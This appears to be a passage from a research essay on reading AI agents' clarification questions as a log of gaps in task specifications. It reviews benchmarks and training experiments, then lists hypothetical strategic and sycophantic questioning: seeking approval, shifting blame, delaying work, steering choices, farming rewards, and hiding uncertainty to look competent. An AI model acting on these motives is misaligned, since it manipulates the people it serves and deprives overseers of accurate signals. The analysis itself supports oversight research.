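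The agent did take some account of the stakes. It asked about once per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 times per run when the gap was benign and the user was very busy. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs with an outcome-critical gap and 58% of runs with a benign one. This difference is in the right direction, but many of GPT-5.2's questions would still lead an overseer to harmless gaps.

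The way agents phrase questions can also distort a count. A language model that reviewed the runs found faulty phrasing in nearly all the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions. The most common fault was bundling several questions into one. An overseer who counts calls to the question tool would count such a bundle as one question, even if it points to three gaps.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

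A log of clarification requests is useful only if agents don't ask when nothing is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of real software problems that human reviewers had judged to be complete. A language model wrote a shortened version of each report that left out most of the detail. The agents received either the full or the shortened version, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told them to check carefully that they had all the information, and the strong one told them asking was critical to success.

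The table gives the share of incomplete reports on which each model asked, followed by the share of complete ones.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
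| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked questions about 94% of the incomplete reports and 93% of the complete ones, so a log of its questions wouldn't show which reports had gaps. Qwen's log would be empty whether or not the instructions had gaps. Only the two Sonnet models separated the groups well, and they needed different prompts to do it. DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, so a company can't assume that encouraging questions will add entries to its log.

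These models are old by now, and the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns. That limit suits shortened reports, where the loss of detail is obvious from the start, but it would miss many of the gaps in *HIL-BENCH*, which become apparent later.

In another experiment, the prompt required the agents to ask questions. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details already in the code. Exploring first helps an overseer because the remaining questions are more likely to concern real gaps in the specification.

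One way to help agents notice more gaps is to have a separate agent look for them. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete software tasks. The combined system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent, and it asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) argues that this method still often misses necessary questions because the model decides whether to ask. Its method collects many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it had a better balance of precision and recall than *Ask or Assume?* and two other methods on all four models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. It also found more of the gaps than Claude Code with the same model. A company could therefore improve its log without changing its model, but it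 couldn't compare the new log with the old one.

### Whether agents ask about what matters

Newer models still ask many questions that aren't about missing requirements. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A language model played 44 different people and stated the tasks in their words, so details went missing because of how someone might talk rather than because a program deleted them. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

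Some of the other 76% of questions could still be sensible, because some simulated users added conditions of their own or wanted to confirm a step before the agent took it. But an overseer looking for omissions in this log would find one in about a quarter of the entries.

The agents met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones. The reworded average was 50% for users with expert knowledge and 40% for retired people, so the same task can have more or fewer gaps depending on who requests it. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on what the user had asked for and got it wrong, so missing information wasn't the main cause of failure. Making GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question wasn't enough to recover the loss.

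*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at which questions matter. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses. The agent gets a request and some records, while an operator, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from both. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must return by 11:40 according to the records, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 also has a new return time, 10:40, but this doesn't change the best plan, which already gets it back by then.

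The researchers call the second fact a twin of the first. The two look equally important, and the agent can only tell them apart by thinking through the plan. An optimisation program works out how much each fact matters. Let *S* be the set of hidden facts that the agent already knows, θ<sub>*S*</sub> the planning problem as it looks with those facts, and ℓ(*x*; θ) the loss from plan *x* in problem θ. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody can carry out. The regret from not knowing a further fact *h* is

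Δ<sub>*h*</sub>(*S*) = min<sub>*x*</sub> max{ℓ(*x*; θ<sub>*S*</sub>), ℓ(*x*; θ<sub>*S*∪{*h*}</sub>)}.

The agent has to choose a plan without knowing whether *h* holds, so the formula selects the plan whose worse result is the least bad. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and the question isn't worth asking. Value of information leads to the same conclusion, but the agent can calculate regret without assigning a probability to *h*.

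The regret for a missing fact also depends on what else the agent knows. For vehicle 1's return time, the regret is 0.353 if the agent has only the records and 0.007 if it also knows all the other hidden facts. For the limit of 25 minutes per ride, the regret rises from 0 with only the records to 0.141 with the other facts. An overseer who ranks gaps one at a time could therefore fix one that stops mattering once the others are closed, and leave another that starts to matter.

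Four models released later in 2026 did poorly at telling these facts apart:

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plans that nobody could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins. On the 17 largest tasks with exact solutions, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts. The models were much better at planning itself than these results suggest. When Tang and colleagues gave them every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out.

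This seems to conflict with *LHAW*, whose agents asked more about outcome-critical gaps than benign ones. The two benchmarks differ in how easy it is to see that a gap matters. A task with no goal is obviously incomplete, but an agent has to work out a schedule before it can see that one vehicle's return time matters and another's doesn't. A log of agents' questions may be a fair guide to the importance of glaring omissions, but the order in which agents ask about similar-looking details is little help in deciding which to fix first.

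### How soon an answer has to arrive

Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information to agents at fixed points in a run. In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of the run. Agents succeeded 78% of the time when they received it at that point, 50% when they received it 30% of the way through, and 44% when they received it halfway through, compared with 40% when they never received it. These runs took between 6 and 20 actions, so the first tenth was only the first action or two.

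The loss was much less steep elsewhere. On software tasks without a clear goal, agents succeeded 46% of the time with no answer, 86% when the answer came 10% of the way through the run, and 71% when it came 90% of the way through. On office tasks the timing had no clear effect, but agents succeeded only 20% of the time even with complete instructions, so there was little room for an answer to help. The results for unclear goals in tool use and in software are each based on about 20 model-task pairs.

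A late answer can also waste work the agent has already done. On the office tasks, when the answer came 90% of the way through the run, 22% of the agent's earlier actions were ones that an agent with complete instructions didn't take. When it came 10% of the way through, none were. Some of the extra actions may have been useful exploration, so 22% is an upper limit on the waste.

These results matter to the manager answering a question mainly if the agent continues without waiting. An agent that pauses for a reply gets the information at the same point in its work whether the manager takes a minute or a day. But if a timeout lets the agent continue, a reply about the goal of a short task might have to arrive within an action or two to help much.

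The overseer usually reads the log after the run that produced the question has ended, so their next chance to help is before another run starts. Adding the missing line to the template gives the next run the information at the very beginning, when it is most useful. If all twenty sales reports start together on Monday morning, the overseer has a week to add the line before the next batch. If the company runs one report first, a question from that run could let the overseer fix the template before the other nineteen start. If a task runs every few minutes, the overseer has much less time, and the company might need to pause the task automatically when the first question arrives.

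### People, simulated users and planted gaps

In most of these experiments, a language model answers the agent's questions instead of a person. To test the effect of this, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, giving 321 replies. The participants had the missing facts in front of them and could check whether the agent's plan worked. Even so, in 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated operator did this in 7% of such replies.

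The effect on the finished work was small, since an agent that is told "no" can try again. With people, 8% of the final plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 6% with the simulated operator. The effect on a request log could be larger. If a manager replies only that a report is wrong, the log entry shows that something was missing but not what, and the overseer has to ask the manager. Tang and colleagues later built a simulated operator that behaved more like their participants. It left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans.

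The simulated users in the other experiments are more helpful than many managers would be, because they are always available and have the complete original task. In *HIL-BENCH*, a well-aimed question gets the exact missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Each planted gap was made by removing information from a finished task, so an answer always exists. None of these experiments includes a requester who never decided what they wanted, although this may be common in a real company.

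A larger problem in applying the results is that every task in *HIL-BENCH* and *LHAW* has something missing. They can't be used to estimate how many questions an agent would ask about complete instructions, which may make up most of a company's work. *Ambig-SWE* does include complete tasks. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the incomplete reports and 8% of the complete ones. At those rates, the share of runs with a question that also have a gap depends heavily on how common gaps are. If half of a company's tasks had gaps, nearly 90% of the runs with a question would have a gap. If one task in twenty had a gap, the figure would be about 27%.

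Planted gaps can also look different from natural ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened reports with real reports that human reviewers had marked as incomplete. The real ones contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. A report full of technical detail may look complete when it isn't, so agents might miss more of these gaps, but the same detail might also help them guess the missing information correctly.

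The experiments leave open what would happen if an overseer pooled questions from many runs of the same task. Pu and colleagues ran each incomplete task three times with each model, but their question rates combine all runs and tasks, so they don't show whether a model asks about different gaps in different runs or misses the same ones every time. Gulati and colleagues recorded about 14 sessions per task for each model, which is closer to a real log. Even with that many sessions, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question.

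## Training experiments that penalize or reward questions

In the tests by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked about most of the incomplete software tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash asked about none. Some of that difference probably comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A question penalty lowers the score when the agent asks any question, or only a certain kind, which raises *c* in the asking rule.

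A developer can write a penalty for questions into the score and decide how large it should be. Training can also discourage questions without any rule about them, because asking never raises the score. An overseer can ask the developer about an explicit penalty, but the developer may not know when training discourages questions without one.

### Penalties that nobody wrote down

Most tasks that developers use for training are complete. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing datasets deliberately put everything the agent needs into the prompt. If nobody is there to answer, a question uses up a step and gives the agent no information. The agent still has to guess at anything the task leaves out, so asking never earns a higher score than guessing immediately, however vague the task is.

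Scoring only the final result can encourage an agent to guess even when it could find out more. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied this in visual puzzles. In one puzzle, a cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has lifted two without finding it. A guess now would be right half the time, and a correct guess scores slightly more than an answer checked by lifting another cup, because each step slightly lowers the score. The agents have no person to ask, but lifting a cup serves the same purpose as a question. Across three models and three sets of puzzles, training on the final result alone lowered accuracy by an average of 1.0 points with one learning method and 5.1 points with another. When Sin and colleagues instead rewarded agents for continuing while the evidence still allowed several answers, accuracy rose by 17.1 points.

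Ratings can also favour immediate answers. In preference training, a person or a model picks the better of two responses, and the trained model learns to produce more of the preferred kind. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in a widely used set of such comparisons, 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones contained at least one question. These figures cover questions of every kind, so they don't show how raters felt about clarification requests in particular. But a rater who compares single responses sees only that a question leaves the task undone, not the better answer it might have led to.

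Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on these comparisons and had it write the supporter's messages in 100 emotional support conversations. As preference training continued, the model asked for clarification less often at the points where the human supporters had. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of its messages to 16%. Clarifying questions were very rare both before and after training, at 0.5% and 0.9% of messages, compared with 3% for people. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that the ratings disfavoured questions than that the training removed clarification requests. The models it tested are also now three years old.

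Later experiments let agents ask questions but still scored only the result. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to answer questions about company accounts. A typical ambiguous query asks for the amount of a loss when the table gives one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model was first trained on about 1,300 sample conversations that included clarifying questions, but it still never asked one. After reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate answers, it asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries, although a simulated user was available to reply.

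By contrast, when Sun and colleagues removed the part of their reward that concerned question quality, their agent asked more and more poor questions as training went on. The models' behaviour before training may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues' model already asked questions on about half of the vague prompts, whereas the accounts model never asked, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows. If so, an overseer who knows only that a developer trained an agent on task success can't tell whether it will ask too few questions or too many.

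None of these experiments trained two copies of a model, one with a person to ask and one without, and then compared how often each asked questions. They therefore don't measure how much training on complete tasks reduces questions, though there is strong reason to expect some reduction.

### What an explicit penalty removes

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, to find the functions in a program that need to change and to answer hard research questions from a collection of documents. A language model first shortened each request to a vague version, cutting software reports from an average of 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then played the user with access to the full request, and sorted the agent's questions by how much effort they would take to answer.

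The reward has a part for task success, a part for questions and a part for following the user's preferences. The part for questions works as follows:

- The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, meaning that the user can answer them from the full request.
- It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question, where the user thinks about it and then replies "I don't know".
- It loses 0.5 for each high-effort question, where the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or inspecting code.

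The simulated users' preferences can matter even more. Some of these users dislike answering questions, and an agent loses a full point if it asks them anything. An agent trained with this penalty should learn not to ask such users questions, even when the task is very vague. Similarly, in the test by Pu and colleagues, Claude asked less when it was told that the user was very busy.

In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues compared versions of the reward with and without the penalties and the bonus. The last column below is the difference between all questions and good ones.

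| Reward for questions | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% | 2.26 |
| Penalty only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.08 |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% | 0.08 |

The penalty eliminated 96% of the poor questions and about 70% of the good ones. The bonus restored some of the good questions, but there were still 57% fewer than with no penalty. An overseer who judged the log by question precision would think it had improved enormously, even though it contained far fewer questions that pointed to gaps in the task specification.

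The number of good questions can differ from the number of gaps found, because an agent that asks nearly five questions may ask about the same missing detail more than once, and one well-chosen question may cover more than two overlapping ones do. So the number of gaps in the log may have fallen by less than 70%. Calculating gap recall would require a list of what each vague request left out, which the comparison doesn't include. The comparison also includes little description of the set-up, so the exact sizes are less reliable than the direction.

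The full training method's results look much better for an overseer. The agent asked questions on 50% of the vague software requests before training and on all of them afterwards. On vague research requests, the rate rose from 51% to 85%. The rate on precise requests stayed low, even though only one in thirteen training prompts was precise. An agent can therefore be explicitly penalized for poor questions and still ask a question in nearly every run where the specification has a gap.

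But on the software task, where requests had lost 94% of their words, the trained agent asked only about 1.2 questions per session. A log of its questions would be a good guide to which requests were incomplete, but a much poorer guide to everything they lacked. If the task repeats, questions from other runs may identify some of the other missing details.

Without the reward for question quality, 38% of sessions demanded little effort from the user, compared with 76% under the full reward. A session also didn't count as low-effort if the agent got a vague task wrong without asking. The agent was also slightly worse at finding the right functions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to agents sending many low-quality questions instead of asking about what was blocking their progress.

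In another test, 33 people with programming experience used the trained agent. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other models, and participants thought the number of questions was about right 79% of the time. However, it asked more questions that took participants a lot of effort to answer than the other models did. Some participants found its questions too general, and some said it kept repeating itself when they couldn't supply a detail. The simulated user was evidently not a very good guide to which questions participants would find easy.

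A simpler penalty subtracts the same amount for every interruption. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, write this as *R* − *wU*, where *R* is the score for the task, *U* is the number of times the agent involves the user and *w* is the weight of the penalty. In their games, *U* counts more than questions, because involving the user includes submitting an answer for checking. They tried three values of *w*. The penalty could reduce the burden on the user, but task performance tended to suffer, and no value improved both. They dropped the flat penalty and instead penalized agents only for turning to the user twice in a row without gathering any information in between. A company that wanted less noise in its log of questions might do something similar and penalize questions that the agent could have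 answered by looking for the information itself.

### Rewards for finding gaps

Elfeki and colleagues trained an agent to look for gaps by rewarding it for its questions and not for completing the task. The agent gains 0.3 for each question that targets a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one it has already resolved. At the end of the run, it also receives the share of gaps it asked about, so finding three out of four adds 0.75.

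Suppose the agent thinks that a question has a chance *q* of being relevant. Leaving aside the reward for coverage, it expects to gain

0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.4*q* − 0.1,

which is positive when *q* is above 25%. Coverage lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds another 0.25, so asking pays when 0.55*q* is greater than 0.1(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 15%. An agent that follows this reward will ask questions that are more likely than not to be irrelevant. That suits an overseer who would rather discard a few bad questions than miss a gap, though the managers who have to answer them may feel differently.

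Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 32B on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision and recall both rose. The share of tasks that the agents solved in at least one of three attempts also rose, even though the reward did not depend on success. Each version also asked better questions in the kind of task it was not trained on, though these gains were smaller. The paper plots the gains without stating their size in the text.

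Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned a general skill of noticing uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The rise in precision supports this, since an agent that merely asked more would have become less precise. But because *HIL-BENCH* has no fully specified tasks, a model that had learned to ask a few specific questions on every task might also have improved in both domains.

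An agent also loses 0.1 for asking about a real flaw in the instructions if the annotators overlooked it and left it off their list. This may rarely happen in an experiment with carefully reviewed tasks. But a company that trained agents on its own templates would have a much less complete list, and its agents could learn to ignore gaps that nobody had spotted yet.

Li and colleagues used clear queries as well as ambiguous ones in their experiment on company accounts, and they penalized silence. Their method, CIGAsk, adds a bonus or a deduction at the end of each attempt:

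| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

If the agent thinks a query is ambiguous with probability *a*, it expects a reward of 0.6*a* − 0.3 from asking and −0.3*a* from staying silent. On these terms alone, it should ask when *a* is above one third. Without the penalty for silence, it should ask only when *a* is above one half.

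CIGAsk also scores what the agent asks. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the agent gets more reward the more the reply raises that probability. A vague request for more context gets a vague reply, so the agent receives little reward for it.

Li and colleagues trained versions with each part removed. About 16% of the queries in their dataset are ambiguous. Assuming the same percentage holds for the test, the last column estimates what share of the runs with a question involved an ambiguous query.

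| Added to the reward for a correct answer | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7% | 3.5% | 32% |
| Score for useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 48% |
| Bonus and deductions for asking | 76.3% | 16.7% | 47% |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 39% |

Changing the reward made the same model, trained on the same data, ten times as likely to ask about an ambiguous query. A company that received the last version in an update would see many new questions about unchanged templates, which is one reason to retest each model version before comparing logs. About six in ten of the runs in which the model asked a question would involve a clear query. With another base model, Gemma-2-9B, the full method asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, which would put precision at about 83%. Knowing how a developer rewarded questions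 is therefore not enough to predict how noisy the log will be.

When Li and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of ambiguous queries on which the agent asked a question fell from 87.3% to 78.9%, though they trained each version only once, so the drop may be chance. The quality of the replies made a larger difference. When a weaker model played the user in training, the agent asked on only 46.2% of ambiguous queries. In a check of eight cases, only one of that simulated user's replies matched its own intention. An agent that gets unreliable answers in training learns that questions don't help much, so a company that trained agents on replies from hurried managers might teach them to stop asking.

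The bonus is also hard to apply in practice because every training query must be labeled as ambiguous or not, which is what an overseer hopes to learn from the log. A company could have people label a sample of its tasks and train on those, but the agent would then learn to miss the ambiguities that the labelers missed.

### Fewer questions at the same success rate

Developers who want to bother users less will aim for agents that get the same results with fewer questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) achieved this with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. It reads an incomplete software report and asks a simulated user all its questions at once, before a separate agent starts the repair.

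| Source of questions | Questions per task | Share answerable | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 37% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 37% | 36.8% |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | | 41.6% |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 with a similar success rate. This is a clear improvement for the person answering, but a more doubtful one for an overseer. A question counts as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the incomplete one doesn't, so each answerable question points to a real omission. At these averages, GPT-5 would ask roughly 1.9 such questions per task and CLARITI 1.1. The log would then contain about 40% fewer pointers to missing information, and an overseer couldn't detect the loss from the agent's success rate.

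CLARITI performed about as well as GPT-5 because it asked about things that help an agent repair software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used 700 incomplete reports to estimate how strongly each type of information was associated with success, then weighted the training reward accordingly. Error messages and similar details had a weight of 0.340, and descriptions of the expected behaviour had a weight of 0.105. After training, 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned errors and 17% concerned expected behaviour, compared with 10% and 22% of GPT-5's. The estimates of importance overlap considerably, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, an agent trained this way would favour questions that help it finish, and an overseer who counted its questions would underestimate how often requesters fail to say what they want.

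The reward has four equal parts, which score whether the questions avoid what the report already says, whether they differ from one another and from questions about other reports, whether the user can answer them, and how important their subjects are. It has no penalty per question, but each part is a share or an average, so adding a weaker question can lower the score. If an agent has one question that the user can certainly answer, adding another with a 60% chance of an answer lowers the expected share of answerable questions from 100% to 80%. Under the reward in *HIL-BENCH*, the same extra question would be well worth asking. An agent that maximizes an average has reason to ask only its best questions, though an overseer would often want the others too.

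Given an incomplete report about Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and a smaller version of GPT-5 asked only about things the report already said. CLARITI asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues consider this the better choice, since bad questions waste the user's time, but they think it is probably a side effect of the scoring rather than a deliberate policy. In a log of CLARITI's requests, this incomplete report would look the same as a complete one.

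Removing the part of the reward for answerable questions reduced success from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the information that the repairing agent receives. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain such a large drop. Something else about the questions may also have changed.

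### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Three of these experiments give a question a lower reward if the user has no answer. Sun and colleagues deduct 0.1 when the user says "I don't know". In *HIL-BENCH*, a question earns points only if the annotators have stored an answer to it, and CLARITI's reward depends on whether the full report contains the answer. This makes sense for the requester, who gains nothing from a question they can't answer. For an overseer, the consequence may be that agents stop asking about matters nobody has decided, though none of the experiments tested this.

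Suppose the agent writing the sales report asks whether refunded orders should count towards revenue, and the regional manager doesn't know. The company may have no rule. If several managers replied "I don't know", the overseer would see that somebody needs to make a decision. In training, each of those replies would have lowered the agent's score. The agent would learn to decide for itself how to treat refunds, and the overseer would never hear about the problem.

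How many questions would disappear depends on the size of the penalty. Under the per-question part of the reward in *HIL-BENCH*, an agent that is sure it has found a gap should still ask unless it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that nobody has an answer. With a harsher penalty, it would stop asking at a lower probability. A deduction of 0.5 for questions that require the user to look something up could suppress questions that are especially useful to an overseer, because when a manager has to ask the finance department, the answer may be exactly the sort of rule that the template should state.

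There are two reasons not to overstate this. Many unanswerable questions are bad ones, such as asking an ordinary user about the order in which a program's internal components run. And even after training, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions still failed the answerability test.

A developer could keep most of the benefit by letting the person answering choose between "I don't know", "Nobody has decided" and "You don't need this", then penalizing only the questions that got the last reply during training. The overseer could also use a log of these replies to see which gaps need a decision and which only need an extra line of text.

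### Caps on questions while the agent works

A company that can't retrain a model can still limit how many questions the model asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one, two and three questions per task with eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, in customer service and online shopping. Once an agent reached its limit, the software refused further questions and the agent carried on without an answer. Questions that the company's rules required, such as checks of a customer's identity, didn't count toward the limit.

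Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on users by giving each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking.

| Limit | Reduction in burden | Loss of task reward | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

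Limiting agents to one question eliminated half the reward they gained from asking questions. Agents with a limit still kept 86–94% of their total reward, but agents that couldn't ask any questions already earned much of it.

A limit on questions also distorts the log. If agents may ask only one question per run, the number of questions no longer shows whether a template has one gap or seven. Agents might ask about different gaps in different runs, in which case the log would gradually cover them all. If they always ask about the most obvious gap, the overseer will learn about the next one only after fixing the first. Agents would then start asking about the next gap after each repair, and someone who watched only the total might think the repair had failed.

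The same limit on questions affects some models much more than others. On telephone support tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A limit of two questions per task would block most of GPT-4.1's questions but probably few of GPT-6-Astra's.

Limits weren't the main reason agents missed requirements, however. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no limit found only 31.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone reporting the value of an agent's questions also report recall.

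They also had the model review each question before sending it. The model could approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it because the agent already had the answer or could look it up. When the model had a record of everything the user had said, this review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without that record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

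Even the better reviewer made a mistake that would matter to an overseer in the shopping tasks, where it treated the sizes or colours listed on a product page as evidence that the agent already had the customer's choice. Recall was 2.9 points lower than for agents that asked equally often without a review. When Zhang and colleagues required an evidence-based reason for every blocked question, the difference shrank to 1.4 points and task reward rose by 5.2 points on the three models they tested. The change didn't carry over to the retail tasks they tried it on.

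Another of their results suggests that companies may not need to restrict good questions so tightly. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and said which was more tiring. Their choices matched the ratings of how worthwhile the questions were 74% of the time, but matched the length of the questions only 57% of the time, not much better than chance. If pointless questions cause the fatigue, penalizing those would relieve managers while removing fewer useful entries from the log.

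### Keeping a record without interrupting anyone

A clarification request needs immediate attention only if the answer is to help the current run. An overseer looking for gaps in the task specification can read it later, so a company could limit interruptions and still have the agent record what it would have asked.

The simplest version is to store every question that a limit or a reviewer blocks. This takes almost no extra work because the agent has already written the question. If an agent writes five questions in a run with a limit of one, the overseer could read the four that were blocked as well as the one that was asked. A question blocked in ten runs could go to a single manager once. Some blocked questions will be needless, so the log should show which questions were blocked and why.

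Blocked questions cover only what an agent tried to ask, and an agent that has learned not to ask may never write the question. The company could therefore also require a short list of assumptions at the end of each run, such as "ranked by revenue; order count was also possible". Matsnev's agents kept a similar record in numbers, reporting at every step how uncertain they were about the request. Neither record would catch a gap that the agent didn't notice.

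Training would have to score the agent's written record of its doubts separately from the questions it puts to a person. If asking a person lowers the score and writing a question down doesn't change it, the penalty gives the agent no reason to hide its doubts, but the agent also has no reason to record them carefully. A developer could reward entries that match a gap deliberately put in the specification and deduct a little for those that don't, as Elfeki and colleagues did for questions, and keep a separate penalty for interrupting the user. Without the deduction, an agent could earn the reward by listing every assumption it could think of.

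The puzzle experiment by Sin and colleagues gives some idea of what such a record might show. Before each action, the agents wrote a line naming the answers they still considered possible, such as "cups 2, 4". The main version of the reward did not depend on this line. Before training, when the evidence was insufficient and their own line named several answers, the models still committed to one of them 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzle. After training, this fell to 0.1–2.2%. In an office task, lines like these from the untrained models would have revealed many guesses that a log of questions would miss.

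The lines weren't very accurate, though. The trained agents named exactly the remaining possibilities on 41–60% of turns in one set of puzzles and 69–75% in another. Adding a reward for accurate lines raised accuracy on the first set from 46% to 70% for one model but lowered it from 60% to 53% for another. It didn't increase the share of puzzles the agents solved. These puzzles also have a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a list of everything a manager might have meant by "top customers" would be harder to write and check.

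These experiments test only parts of the remedy. Zhang and colleagues measured how blocking questions affected task reward and the burden on users, but not what an overseer could have learned from the blocked questions. Sin and colleagues' experiment had no requester and no specification to repair. A direct test would need little new equipment. Researchers could give agents tasks with planted gaps, allow one question per run, record both the questions the software refuses and the agent's assumptions, and count how many gaps appear in each record. Including tasks without gaps would show how many false entries an overseer would have to read to find the real gaps.

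## Questions asked for strategic or sycophantic reasons

The asking rule describes an agent that asks a question only because it needs the answer. But a question also affects the person who reads it and leaves a record. A strategic question is one that an agent asks for the sake of those effects. A sycophantic question is one that it asks to please someone or get approval when it doesn't need the answer. An agent could ask either kind without having feelings or wanting anything. For example, if training gave higher scores to runs in which a manager approved a plan, the agent could come to ask for approval more often.

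In the sales report, the possible motives might look like this:

| Motive | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| To obtain approval | The template already specifies revenue, but the agent asks, "I've ranked by revenue, as you prefer. Is that right?" |
| To shift blame | It has settled on revenue, but asks the manager to confirm so that the log shows the manager made the choice |
| To avoid or delay work | Before opening a slow and messy sales database, it asks which date format to use, and stops |
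| To steer the person | It offers "Revenue (standard)" and "Order count (slow, less reliable)" because revenue is easier to calculate |
| To collect a reward | Its training rewarded questions, so it asks whether the report should be in English, as it is every week |
| To look competent | It sees that "top" is unclear, but guesses and says nothing |

An agent that stays silent to look competent keeps a question out of the log, while the other motives add one. An agent can also steer the answer to a question about a real gap. If the template lacks a ranking rule, the agent is right to ask for one, but the manager may choose revenue only because of how the agent described the options. The overseer would then find the gap but fill it with the wrong rule.

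### What a free question can reveal

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. When the two want different things, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The closer their preferences are, the more informative the message can be.

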